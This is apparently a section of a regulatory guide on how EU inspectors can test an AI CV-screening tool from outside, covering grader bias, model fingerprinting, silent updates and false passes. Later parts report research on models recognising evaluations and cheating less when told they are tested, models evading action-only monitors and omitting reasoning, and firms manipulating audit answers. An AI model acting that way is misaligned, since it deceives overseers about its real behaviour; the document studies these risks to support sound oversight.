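A simple program can compare the CV tool's numerical scores, but written answers are harder to grade. Someone has to decide whether the tool's explanation of a score is accurate, or whether a chatbot's advice is complete, and thousands of answers are too many for most inspectorates to read. Testers therefore often use another language model to grade them.

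A grader's mistakes can bias the measured failure rate. Suppose 2% of a product's answers are wrong, and the grader catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the correct ones. The measured failure rate will be 6.7%, more than three times the true figure, because correct answers far outnumber wrong ones. If people have graded a sample of the same answers, the inspector can estimate both kinds of error and correct the rate. In this example, (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) gives 2% again. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a correction for this bias, with confidence intervals.

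Some grading errors are systematic. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that AI graders can favour an answer because of its position or because they wrote it themselves, and can grade the same answer differently on another run. An inspector can reduce these problems by shuffling the answers, using a grader from a different company than the model under test, and grading a sample twice.

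AI graders may also be worse at judging text written by a machine, which is what an inspector of AI products has to grade. *BenGER* (2026) compared an AI grader with human reviewers who graded blind on problems in German law. On average, the AI's marks were almost identical to the reviewers', but the reviewers differed from each other by about 24 points on the same answer. In a separate comparison with an expert's marks, GPT-5.4-mini was good enough to replace a human grader for solutions written by people, but not for solutions written by language models. Only a few people did the human grading, so the result suggests a problem but does not measure it precisely.

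A sensible arrangement is to have an LLM grade the clear cases and people grade the rest. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) found that the grader's self-reported confidence most reliably predicted which grades were correct. However, the graders tended to report high confidence, so the threshold for human review has to be set for each model.

De la Fuente and colleagues combined human and AI review. For ordinary voter questions, an AI model flagged possible errors, seven analysts graded the answers, and analysts then independently reviewed 300 of those answers a second time. For misleading questions, an AI model graded the answers, and analysts checked 5% of them and found the model's grades between 92% and 100% accurate. An authority that expects a company to challenge its findings should have a person confirm each individual failure it cites.

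### Is the fault in the product or the model?

If the paired tests show a penalty for career breaks, the inspector can open an account with the US company, as any developer could, and run the same pairs directly on the model. One set of runs would use the system prompt obtained from the CV firm, and another would replace it with a short neutral instruction to score the CV. Comparing the results suggests where to look for the cause of the penalty.

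| Full product | Model with the firm's prompt | Model without the firm's prompt | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Penalty | Penalty | The model |
| Penalty | Penalty | No penalty | The prompt, or the model's response to it |
| Penalty | No penalty | No penalty | Retrieved documents, filters, fine-tuning or the firm's own code |
| No penalty | No penalty | Penalty | The model, but the firm's prompt corrects it |

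The inspector should compare the size of the penalty in the product and in the model, as well as whether each is statistically significant. A five-point penalty in the product and a four-point penalty in the model may be the same effect, even if only the larger one is statistically significant.

The comparison is invalid if the versions differ in some way that the inspector hasn't noticed:

- The product uses a different version of the model from the one that the inspector called.
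- The firm fine-tuned the model, so the standard version isn't the one inside the product.
- The settings differ, such as how much randomness the model uses or how long it reasons.
- The product searches the web or retrieves documents, and the direct call doesn't.
- The model's owner applies safeguards to one route and not to the other.

These differences can be hard to remove. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat interfaces and through the matching APIs. They tested seven systems on nine sets of questions, sending each question both ways within seconds to reduce the chance of an update in between. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Adding system prompts to the API calls and varying the settings didn't reliably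 close the gap.

Wang and colleagues had to use publicly circulated system prompts, which may have been incomplete or out of date. An inspector of the CV tool is better placed because the firm must hand over the real prompt and its software calls the model through the API. If the firm's logs contain the exact text it sent, the inspector can resend it. This should produce a much closer match than Wang and colleagues could achieve, although they didn't test products of this kind.

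Even a close match can only supplement a test of the product. The firm sells the complete product, and the product's filters may block a fault in the model or add one of their own.

### The test of seven chatbots on voting rules

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a test of chatbots led to a dispute over whether the testers had examined the products that voters use. The US nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the test, and the company Dewey Digital ran it. According to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), the testers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October, they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

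In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The testers judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained such an error, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. NPR reported both the objection and the reply in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

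The objection is plausible because companies do add election features to their chatbots. OpenAI has built information about registration, deadlines and polling places into ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Testing the underlying model through the API could miss these features. For Claude, web search probably matters most, since a model that doesn't search may give the deadline from an earlier election. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports that two of its models searched the web for 92% and 95% of test questions about the midterms.

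The nonprofit's reply is convincing if it asked the same questions on the website at about the same time. A small check would have been enough. If about a third of 100 website answers had also been wrong, the true error rate there would probably lie between 24% and 43%. That estimate would be imprecise, but it would show that the safeguards had not removed most of the errors.

De la Fuente and colleagues also found Claude less accurate than ChatGPT's model, but their study can't settle the matter because they too tested both through an API. They acknowledged that voters might see different results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) explains that researchers often accept this limitation because testing through a chat interface is difficult and costly.

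A market surveillance authority should run its main test on the product as customers use it, since the company could challenge an order based on API tests by objecting that the product may behave differently. If the authority needs the API to run enough trials, it should first run a few hundred cases through both the product and the API and check that the results agree.

### Which legal requirements can outputs test?

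Some of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems concern how the product performs, and others concern what the company did while developing it. Testing from outside mainly provides evidence about performance.

| Requirement | What outputs can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the tool reaches the right result by an agreed measure | Whether the firm chose its own measures and pass mark with care |
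| Robustness | Whether a typo, a different file format or text hidden in a CV changes the score | How the tool copes with conditions that nobody tried |
| Absence of bias | How large the gap is between otherwise identical applicants | Where the gap came from, and whether the firm knew |
| Data governance | A symptom of poor data at most | How the firm selected, checked and documented its data |
| Risk management | Whether a foreseeable problem remains in the product | Whether the firm identified, assessed and reviewed its risks |

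Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to perform consistently throughout its lifetime. One round of tests can't show whether it does, so the inspector has to repeat the same cases months later.

Data governance and risk management are separate duties, under Articles 10 and 9 of the Act, and good test results don't prove that a firm has met them. A firm that never checked its fine-tuning data may, by luck, have a tool that treats every matched pair alike. It has still broken the rules on data, and the next batch of old CVs it trains on may bias the tool. Another firm may have checked its data thoroughly and still sell a tool that penalises career breaks, because the underlying model already did so. The inspector has to read both firms' files to find out which one checked its data.

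## How can an authority tell which model is inside and whether it has changed?

An inspector's test results apply only to the version of the CV tool that was tested, and a hosted model can change without notice. The inspector therefore has to establish which model the tool used during the tests, and check later whether it still uses the same one.

A firm's statement about which model its product uses may be wrong. The firm might name an expensive model in its technical file and use a cheaper one, or it might not know that its supplier has replaced the model. Such *model substitution* can also happen at a reseller. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists several forms, including swapping in a smaller model from the same family or an unrelated model, and acknowledges that a company may substitute a model by accident. If the firm names the wrong model, the case can go to the wrong authority,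 because the AI Office supervises most products whose seller also developed the model.

### Names, contracts and invoices

The easiest check is to compare the model named in the technical file with the supplier contract, the invoices, the firm's software settings and its API call logs. If the file lists a large model but the invoices for the same month are for a small one, the firm needs to explain the discrepancy.

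A model name with a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, normally refers to one fixed version. A general name, such as gpt-4o, may refer to whichever version the supplier currently offers under it, so a firm that uses one has in effect accepted updates that the supplier chooses.

The EU's code of practice includes a *Model Documentation Form* for model providers. It has entries for a unique model name, a list of the public versions that the documentation covers, and "model authenticity", which is evidence of where the model comes from. This evidence can be a secure hash of the model's files if the provider distributes them, or the web address of the service if it doesn't. The CV firm receives the name, but the authenticity entry is only for authorities, which request it through the AI Office.

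If the firm runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the inspector can compute the hash of the firm's copy and compare it with the developer's. Matching hashes show that the files are identical. A mismatch is harder to interpret because the firm may have fine-tuned the model or compressed it to save money. For a hosted model, the web address shows where requests go but not which model processes them. The Form also requires this evidence only "where available".

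### Identifying a model by its answers

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models gave their own name correctly and that several gave the name of another developer's model, usually because their developers had trained them on another model's outputs. A system prompt can also instruct a model to give a false name.

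Fingerprinting identifies a model by asking questions that different models answer in distinctive ways. Pasquini and colleagues chose eight, including one that asks who created the model, one that makes a request it should refuse and one that mixes several languages in a sentence. They trained a small classifier on the answers of 42 models, then tested it on simulated applications whose system prompts and settings were not in the training data. It identified the right model 95% of the time. When they added a model to the reference collection without retraining the classifier, accuracy on that model averaged 81%.

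Richardeau, Le Merrer, Penzo and Tredan took a similar approach, modelled on the game of 20 questions, in which a short series of yes-or-no questions shows whether two models are the same. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models for single words, such as a colour, a bird or a smell. Most models give the same popular answers, but each also has a few unusual ones that it repeats. The method has three steps:

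1. Ask each known model every question several times and count its answers.
2. Put the same questions to the unknown model.
3. Work out how probable its answers would be for each known model, and choose the model that makes them most probable.

An answer that a model has never given makes that model a much less likely match but doesn't rule it out. With 40 answers, the method identified the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. An authority could defend this result more easily than a classifier's, because anyone can read the answers and see which models usually give them.

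A fingerprint can only match a model to one in the collection. The company Writer, for example, sells Palmyra X5 under its own brand without disclosing which other model, if any, it started from. Parikh found that Palmyra's answers most resembled those of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight Chinese model, and vice versa. This doesn't prove that Writer built Palmyra from Qwen3, but an authority could use the match as a reason to ask Writer whether it did.

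### Comparing two sets of outputs

Often the inspector already has the name of a model and wants to know whether the product uses it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source. For the CV tool, the test could work as follows.

1. **Reference outputs.** The inspector sends 25 CVs to the US company's model, ten times each, using the CV firm's own system prompt, and keeps the 250 explanations.
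2. **Product outputs.** The inspector submits the same CVs to the tool, also ten times each.
3. **Distance.** For any two explanations of the same CV, a program lines up the text and calculates the share of positions with the same character. Suppose the average is 0.31 within the reference set, 0.33 within the product set and 0.27 between the sets. The distance is 0.31 + 0.33 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.10. If both sets came from the same source, it would be close to zero.
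4. **False-alarm rate.** The program shuffles the explanations of each CV between the two sets and recalculates the distance, 1,000 times. If only 12 shuffles give a distance of 0.10 or more, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1.2% of the time. An inspector who accepts a false-alarm rate of 5% would conclude that the sources differ. At 1%, the inspector would not.

With about ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, this kind of test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compressing the model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. It detected the replacement of one model with another almost every time, although the rate fell to about 75% for some pairs within Meta's Llama family.

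An inspector can also use the product's own earlier outputs as the reference set to test whether the product has changed. An inspector who saved every output in March can run this comparison in June without anything from the US company.

If the model has open weights, the authority can run it on its own computers and use a more detailed test. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes a single answer from the API for each prompt and ranks it against about 100 answers from the local copy. The test needs the probabilities that the local copy assigns to each word, so it can't check a model that only its owner can run.

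### What audits of commercial APIs have found

In summer 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and found that 11 produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together.ai, one of the companies tested, and all of its services passed, but according to the paper, the company didn't see the results before publication. A failed test shows only that the outputs differ, so even a compressed copy of the right model can fail.

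The worst results come from unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the official service isn't available. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models at each of three such services. In 11 of the 24 cases, the fingerprint matched a different model from the one on sale. Two services sold "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

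Parikh found far fewer problems at OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosting companies. Of 96 services offering open models, 92 matched the model they advertised. One service sold Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick. Its replies identified it as Gemma 4, and the bills for each message matched Gemma 4's count of tokens, the pieces of text by which providers charge. Another mismatch was consistent with the advertised model running with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unexplained. One of those was on the model developer's own API, so a mismatch does not prove fraud. The audit took 36,918 calls and cost $7.20.

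A European firm that buys from a model company or a large cloud provider probably has more in common with the OpenRouter sample than with the grey market. This affects how much weight an inspector should give a failed fingerprint. When Zhang and colleagues tested services whose models they knew, the LLMmap fingerprint wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of swaps. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 products contain a different model from the one their sellers name. With those error rates, an inspector who tested all 1,000 would flag 38 of the 40, along with 29 honest products, so more than four in ten flags would be wrong. A failed fingerprint is therefore a good reason to demand invoices and logs, but it is weak evidence on which to base an order.

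A product whose answers match a known model may still perform worse than the official service. The answers from all three grey-market services matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they were right on only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84% for the official service. The services may have run the right model with its reasoning reduced to save money. The inspector should record the model's settings as well as its name.

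### Testing a finished product

Most of these experiments used an API that answers any question. The CV tool accepts only CVs and job descriptions, and adds its own instructions to every request.

Even a short system prompt makes fingerprinting less accurate. Telling the models "You are a helpful assistant" lowered the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 9 percentage points, and giving them a name and a friendly manner lowered it by 9 to 16. Asking 31 questions four times each brought accuracy back above 90%. A commercial prompt may run to several pages, so it could lower accuracy more than these single sentences did.

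System prompts disrupt two-sample tests more seriously. In earlier research that Parikh cites, an added prompt made the test by Gao, Liang and Guestrin reject honest models 67% of the time. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test designed to tolerate ordinary differences in how companies run a model. It raised few false alarms on 26 honest services, but it flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Nearly every AI product adds such a prompt, so the reference outputs in the worked example use the CV firm's prompt, which the inspector can demand. If the tool also retrieves documents, the inspector should resend the full text of each request from the firm's logs.

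Filters can block the questions a fingerprint depends on. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced answers that revealed the model's name or refused a request, accuracy fell by more than half, although other kinds of question restored most of it. A recruitment tool that accepts only CVs also blocks these questions, even if its provider isn't trying to hide the model. *AdaptPrint* (2026) describes how to get round such filters with natural questions about the product's own subject that force the model to decide a fixed set of trade-offs. For the recruitment tool, these could be applications that set long experience against a recent qualification.

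It may be easier to bypass the tool and have the firm send the one-word questions through its own API account, with no system prompt, while the inspector watches. The inspector must then check the firm's code and logs to confirm that the tool uses the same account and model name. A covert check through the tool is still useful because, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns, a dishonest firm could recognise unusual test questions and send them to the model it claims to use.

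Fine-tuning changes a model's answers even on subjects that the new examples don't cover. Gao, Liang and Guestrin could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after a single training pass through 1,000 examples. If the CV firm has fine-tuned the model, the inspector needs to compare the product with the fine-tuned version rather than the standard one, and can only reach that version through the firm's account. Fingerprinting can also confuse standard and fine-tuned versions. LLMmap was least reliable at identifying a Llama model, which it often misclassified as another company's fine-tuned version.

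Some products send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If one request in ten goes to a second model, there is a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of the eight questions in a fingerprint test will reach it. In experiments by Mei and colleagues, two older tests failed to detect this level of mixing in 200 requests once they had been adjusted to tolerate legitimate variation. Their new test usually detected it, but almost never did in one case where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. The new test also needs the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model the inspector will learn more from logs that record the model name for every request.

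### Detecting silent updates

Unannounced changes have affected large products. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that faulty or unauthorised system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times in 2025. In the same year, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone identified the cause. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

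Chauvin and colleagues developed a way to detect such changes. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally begins its answer to a given input with the same word every time. For a few inputs, two words have almost the same probability of coming first, so the first word varies. Even a tiny change in the model can widen the gap between them, so that one word always comes first. The tester sends random inputs three times each, keeps those that produce different first words, and later checks whether they still do. For most of the commercial services tested, finding enough of these inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that also rely only on outputs.

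Users of the CV tool can't control the randomness setting, so the firm would have to run this check through its API account. The check can't distinguish a harmful update from a harmless one, and new hardware may also trigger it. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year on an unchanged model. If the firm repeats each failed test and acts only if the repeat also fails, it can expect about one false alarm a year, provided the errors are independent.

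### When does an update make it a new product?

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system after it goes on sale is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it affects compliance with the high-risk requirements. A change to the intended purpose also counts. The provider must then assess the system again as if it were new. The Act's preamble gives the same meaning to the "significant" design change that ends the exemption for older systems, so a firm that replaces the model in an older system in 2028 must apply this test.

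The definition doesn't depend on who makes the change, so an update by the US company can count as a modification of the CV tool even if the firm never asked for it. Whether the modification is substantial depends mainly on its effect. A faster version that scores the same CVs in the same way probably isn't substantial. If the score gap between matched CVs grows from two points to five, compliance is in question. The answer is uncertain when nobody has measured the effect, but the preamble refers to changes that "may affect" compliance, which suggests that a firm can't avoid a new assessment by not testing.

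*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a more explicit rule, under which a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements it has to meet (such as accuracy and fairness) and the level at which it meets them. Taken literally, the last condition is too strict for a language model, because its scores vary from one run to the next. The condition becomes workable if the firm states in advance how much variation it will accept.

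The firm can also reduce the number of new assessments by planning for updates in advance. In its original assessment, it could state that the supplier will update the model, list the tests it will run on each new version and set limits for the results. An update that passes would then be a planned change. The Act doesn't specify whether such a general plan is enough. As with the FDA's change control plans, the firm also can't foresee an update that its supplier hasn't disclosed.

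Ferrario also points out that the Act has no clear test for whether two versions in use at the same time are the same system. If the CV firm writes a separate prompt for each large employer, results from the inspector's small account may not apply to theirs. The inspector should ask for a list of these configurations before choosing which to test.

### When to test again

The Act sets no interval for repeating tests. A reasonable schedule would combine small, frequent checks by the firm with full tests when something changes.

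| Occasion | What the firm should run |
|---|---|
| Every day or week | A short set of fixed prompts, compared with the first results |
| Two failed checks in a row | A fingerprint and a few hundred matched CVs, along with a question to the supplier |
| A new model, system prompt or set of fine-tuning examples | The full accuracy and bias tests, before release |
| The supplier announces that it will retire a version | The full tests on the replacement, before the switch |
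| A year without a detected change | The full tests, in case the checks missed something |

The authority can ask for these records and repeat a sample of the tests. It should also run the short set of prompts at the start and end of its own inspection. If the results differ, the model may have changed partway through, and the inspector should analyse the earlier and later CV scores separately.

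## When does testing from outside give the wrong answer?

The most damaging error in an outside test is a false pass, where a product that breaks the rules passes the test. Nobody investigates further, and the company may cite the result later. A false pass has three main causes. The sample may miss the cases where the product fails, the company may recognise the inspector and serve a better-behaved product, or the model may detect the test and respond differently. A test can also make a product look worse than it is in ordinary use, but this error is easier to correct because the company will object.

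### Faults that the sample misses

A random sample works well for faults spread evenly across users, but it can miss the many faults that are concentrated in a small group. Suppose one CV in 200 mentions time spent caring for a disabled relative, and the tool wrongly rejects half of those applicants. The overall failure rate is 0.25%. An inspector who submits 299 random CVs has only a 53% chance of seeing at least one of these rejections, and could easily dismiss a single odd result. If a complaint prompts the inspector to write ten CVs that mention such care, the chance rises to 99.9%.

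Other faults appear only under conditions that the inspector has no reason to try. The tool might cut off long CVs when an employer uploads 500 at once. Or someone might have tampered with the fine-tuning examples so that one unusual phrase always gets a top score. Applicants who know the phrase won't complain, and the inspector wouldn't discover it by testing any realistic number of ordinary CVs.

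### Companies that recognise the inspector

The CV firm could write a few lines of code to give the inspector's account a gentler system prompt. The US company would find it harder to single out the inspector, because it receives the inspector's CVs mixed with those of the firm's other customers. It could more easily identify an inspector who opened an API account in the authority's name.

Volkswagen did something similar with its cars, but there is little public evidence of AI companies doing it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) mentions reports that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently during an academic study than before it. Such a difference doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive the researchers.

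A company can also behave honestly during the inspection and change its product afterwards. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, asked what an auditor could still guarantee in that case. They assumed that the company could change any answer except those to cases already tested, since the auditor could resubmit those. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate stays within a chosen margin of error for every model the company could switch to under this rule.

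Random sampling doesn't meet that standard, as a small example adapted from theirs shows. Suppose only 400 different CVs exist, 200 with a career break and 200 without.

1. The inspector submits 100 CVs from each group. The tool shortlists 30 from each, so the measured gap is zero.
2. The firm changes its model. The new one gives the same answers for the 200 tested CVs, but rejects every untested CV with a break and shortlists every untested CV without one.
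3. The tool now shortlists 30 of the 200 applicants with a break (15%) and 130 of the 200 without (65%). The gap is 50 percentage points, and repeating the original test would still show none.

An inspector can do better when the model is simple. If the tool only added points for each year of experience and each qualification, a few well-chosen CVs would reveal the formula, and the firm couldn't change the other scores without also changing some that the inspector had already seen. Yan and Zhang designed methods for choosing such test cases, but these methods depend on knowing what type of model the firm uses.

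This advantage disappears with models flexible enough to fit any set of answers. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that for such models no method of choosing test cases gives a better guarantee than random sampling. They also worked out how far apart the lowest and highest possible gaps are after the audit:

range = 2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂)

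Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of each group's possible cases that the auditor has tested. In the example both are 0.5, so the range is 1, or 100 percentage points. It runs from a 50-point gap against one group to a 50-point gap against the other. With real CVs, the number of possible cases is practically unlimited, so both shares are close to zero and the range is close to its maximum of 2. The audit therefore guarantees almost nothing about a company that is free to change its answers to all the cases the auditor hasn't tested.

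Godinot and colleagues tested the link between flexibility and manipulation on four kinds of fairly simple model, using data on exam results, reoffending and income. More flexible models left more room for manipulation, and on two of the three data sets the range came close to 2. The experiments didn't include language models, but these are far more flexible than the models tested.

The result describes a worst case. A firm that rejected every applicant with a career break would soon lose customers or attract complaints. The guarantee also applies to only a single audit, and an inspector can return with CVs the firm has never seen.

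### How much can a company hide during the test?

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues studied the case where a company gives the auditor different answers from the ones its users get. The auditor has a private set of cases with known correct answers. To hide unequal treatment, the company has to change some of its answers to the auditor. Some of the changed answers will be wrong, so an unusually high error rate on the private set suggests manipulation.

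The firm may need to change only a few answers. If the CV tool shortlists 150 of 500 applicants without a career break and 100 of 500 with one, the firm can hide the ten-percentage-point gap by changing 50 of the 1,000 answers. It would pick borderline applicants, on whom experienced recruiters disagree anyway.

In simulated audits with US census data and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Even with as many as 5,000 test cases, the gap that a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four set-ups, where the task was to say whether the person in a photograph was smiling. Honest models make few mistakes on that easy task, so extra ones stand out. Judging CVs is probably closer to the harder tasks, where a dishonest company's changes look like ordinary errors.

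The simulations give the company an advantage because it receives all the test cases at once and knows they are tests. An inspector who submits CVs a few at a time through an ordinary account makes manipulation harder. The inspector should also keep the test cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that a company that knows which answers the auditor considers plausible can always choose answers that look both fair and honest.

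Providers can often infer which group a test case belongs to and then even out the results between groups, as *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) notes. The paper proposes a protocol under which a provider must falsify far more answers to hide the same unfairness, which makes the manipulation easier to detect. This guarantee is theoretical, but a market surveillance authority can get some of the same benefit by disguising its tests.

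### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, even if nobody at either company intends it. Training data includes a lot of text about AI testing, and an artificial scenario can contain clues that it is a test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as US models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, noted in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

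AI agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with some independence. A common safeguard is to have a second AI system review an agent's actions and written reasoning, so that it can stop the agent before it does harm. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind the announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

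Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. When they do write it out, they are better at omitting particular things if told to. In simulations, they also evaded monitors that checked only their actions more often than earlier models did. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to the Chinese outlet ifeng. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where a model would need long reasoning to misbehave, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

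Much of this has little bearing on a check of the CV tool. Scoring a CV is a short task, and the inspector counts scores without relying on the model's account of its reasoning. The 96% figure also shows only that the model considered the possibility of a test, which is different from changing its behaviour. The findings matter more in three situations:

- The product is an agent, such as a customer service system that can issue refunds. An inspector who tries it in an artificial environment may see better conduct than customers do.
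- The firm's risk assessment relies on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The inspector should ask for evidence that the monitor still works with the model now in use.
- The inspector wants to know why an applicant got a low score. The tool's written explanation may leave out the real reason.

How much a model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test seems to depend on the model and on what it thinks the tester wants. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice spent a couple of days on the work, tested only one environment, and calls the results very tentative.

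In a study at OpenAI, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions pushed the results in opposite directions. So a model that misreads a test may fail it and still behave acceptably with customers, and an inspector can't assume that recognizing a test makes a product look better than it is.

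### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

In January 2024, Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending inputs and reading outputs could not support a serious audit. They gave five main reasons:

- A tester can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and good results on those may not carry over to the rest.
- The tester can't study parts of the system, such as a filter and the model behind it, separately.
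- The results can mislead, for instance when the test cases are poorly chosen.
- Methods that explain a model's decisions from its outputs alone are often unreliable.
- A list of failures gives little guidance on how to fix them.

Casper and colleagues argued that, with white-box access, testers could use the model's internal calculations to search directly for inputs that make it fail. Testers could also fine-tune the model to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show, and look inside it for the cause of a behaviour. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, data and internal test results, since these show how the company developed the system.

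Later work has strengthened parts of this argument. Godinot and colleagues put the first reason in mathematical form and hoped their results would persuade governments to give regulators more than black-box access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that even thorough tests of a finished model can come too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer is still using the model internally. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's employees, and it has an interest in the outcome because it has been taking steps to become such an evaluator. Its main concern is the loss of control over the most advanced models.

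Some of the five objections are weaker for an inspector of the CV tool. An authority can legally demand documents, prompts and data sets, so it isn't restricted to inputs and outputs. It can also run the US company's model with and without the firm's prompt, which lets it test the parts separately to some extent. The first objection still applies, and it is still difficult to explain what happens inside the model.

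### Proving a breach and proving compliance

A more basic reply to Casper and colleagues is that many rules in product law concern how a product behaves in use, which an inspector can observe without knowing how the product works. If the tool consistently scores applicants with a career break lower than otherwise identical applicants without one, that is a fact about the product, whatever its weights contain. Similarly, an inspector can measure the lead in a toy's paint without understanding the paint's chemistry.

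Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor has to witness misconduct to prove it, which may take only a few cases, but would have to try every possible input to prove its absence. Market surveillance mostly involves proving misconduct.

Manipulation doesn't weaken proof of a breach much either. A firm has a motive to make its product look better to an inspector, but rarely worse, so a fault that appears despite the firm's efforts is strong evidence, provided the inspector has ruled out mistakes in the test. Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason to try to reproduce an important failure under realistic conditions before issuing an order.

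This reply justifies acting on outside tests that find a fault, but it is a poor reason to rely on them when they find none. Some of the AI Act's duties concern what the firm did while developing the product, which an inspector can't determine from its outputs. And although an authority never formally clears a product, an inspector with 50 other cases will probably close one if the tests find no fault, and a rejected applicant is no better off because the file is marked "no fault found" instead of "compliant".

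### Making a test harder to recognise

Unlike the Commission, a national inspector has no power to make a model provider switch off logging during an evaluation. The firm will see every request, so the inspector has to make the requests look ordinary.

A new account that uploads 600 CVs in an afternoon looks like a test. An authority would do better to open several accounts in advance, with different business names and payment cards, and submit batches of normal size over several weeks. Better still, an employer that already uses the tool could agree to include test CVs among its real ones. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to announce themselves, but EU market surveillance authorities don't have to. An authority can also run an announced test and a covert one in the same week. If the announced test gives clearly better results, the difference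 is a reason to investigate the firm.

The inspector also needs to disguise the test cases. Matched CVs greatly reduce the number of submissions needed, but a simple program can spot two that are identical except for one detail. The inspector can send the two versions through different accounts several days apart, though the model may change in between. Alternatively, the inspector can have several people write CVs in their own words, then add career breaks to a random selection of the CVs. This leaves no matched pairs to detect, and differences in wording will tend to average out between CVs with and without breaks, but the test needs a larger sample.

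Logs from real use are probably the best protection, because they contain answers the tool gave before the firm knew of any inspection. An EU authority can often get these answers from the logs employers must keep, although Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe access to unmanipulated answers as ideal but unrealistic. The inspector can resubmit CVs that the tool scored last month and compare the scores. If applicants who scored 58 then score 71 now, the firm has either changed the tool or treated the inspector differently, and should be able to show which.

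The authority should choose which logs to examine. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) shows how an audited company that selects the data can turn a failing fairness result into a passing one through small changes that have little visible effect on the data as a whole. The authority can reduce this risk by picking the dates itself, taking the logs from employers where possible, and checking the number of entries against the company's API bills.

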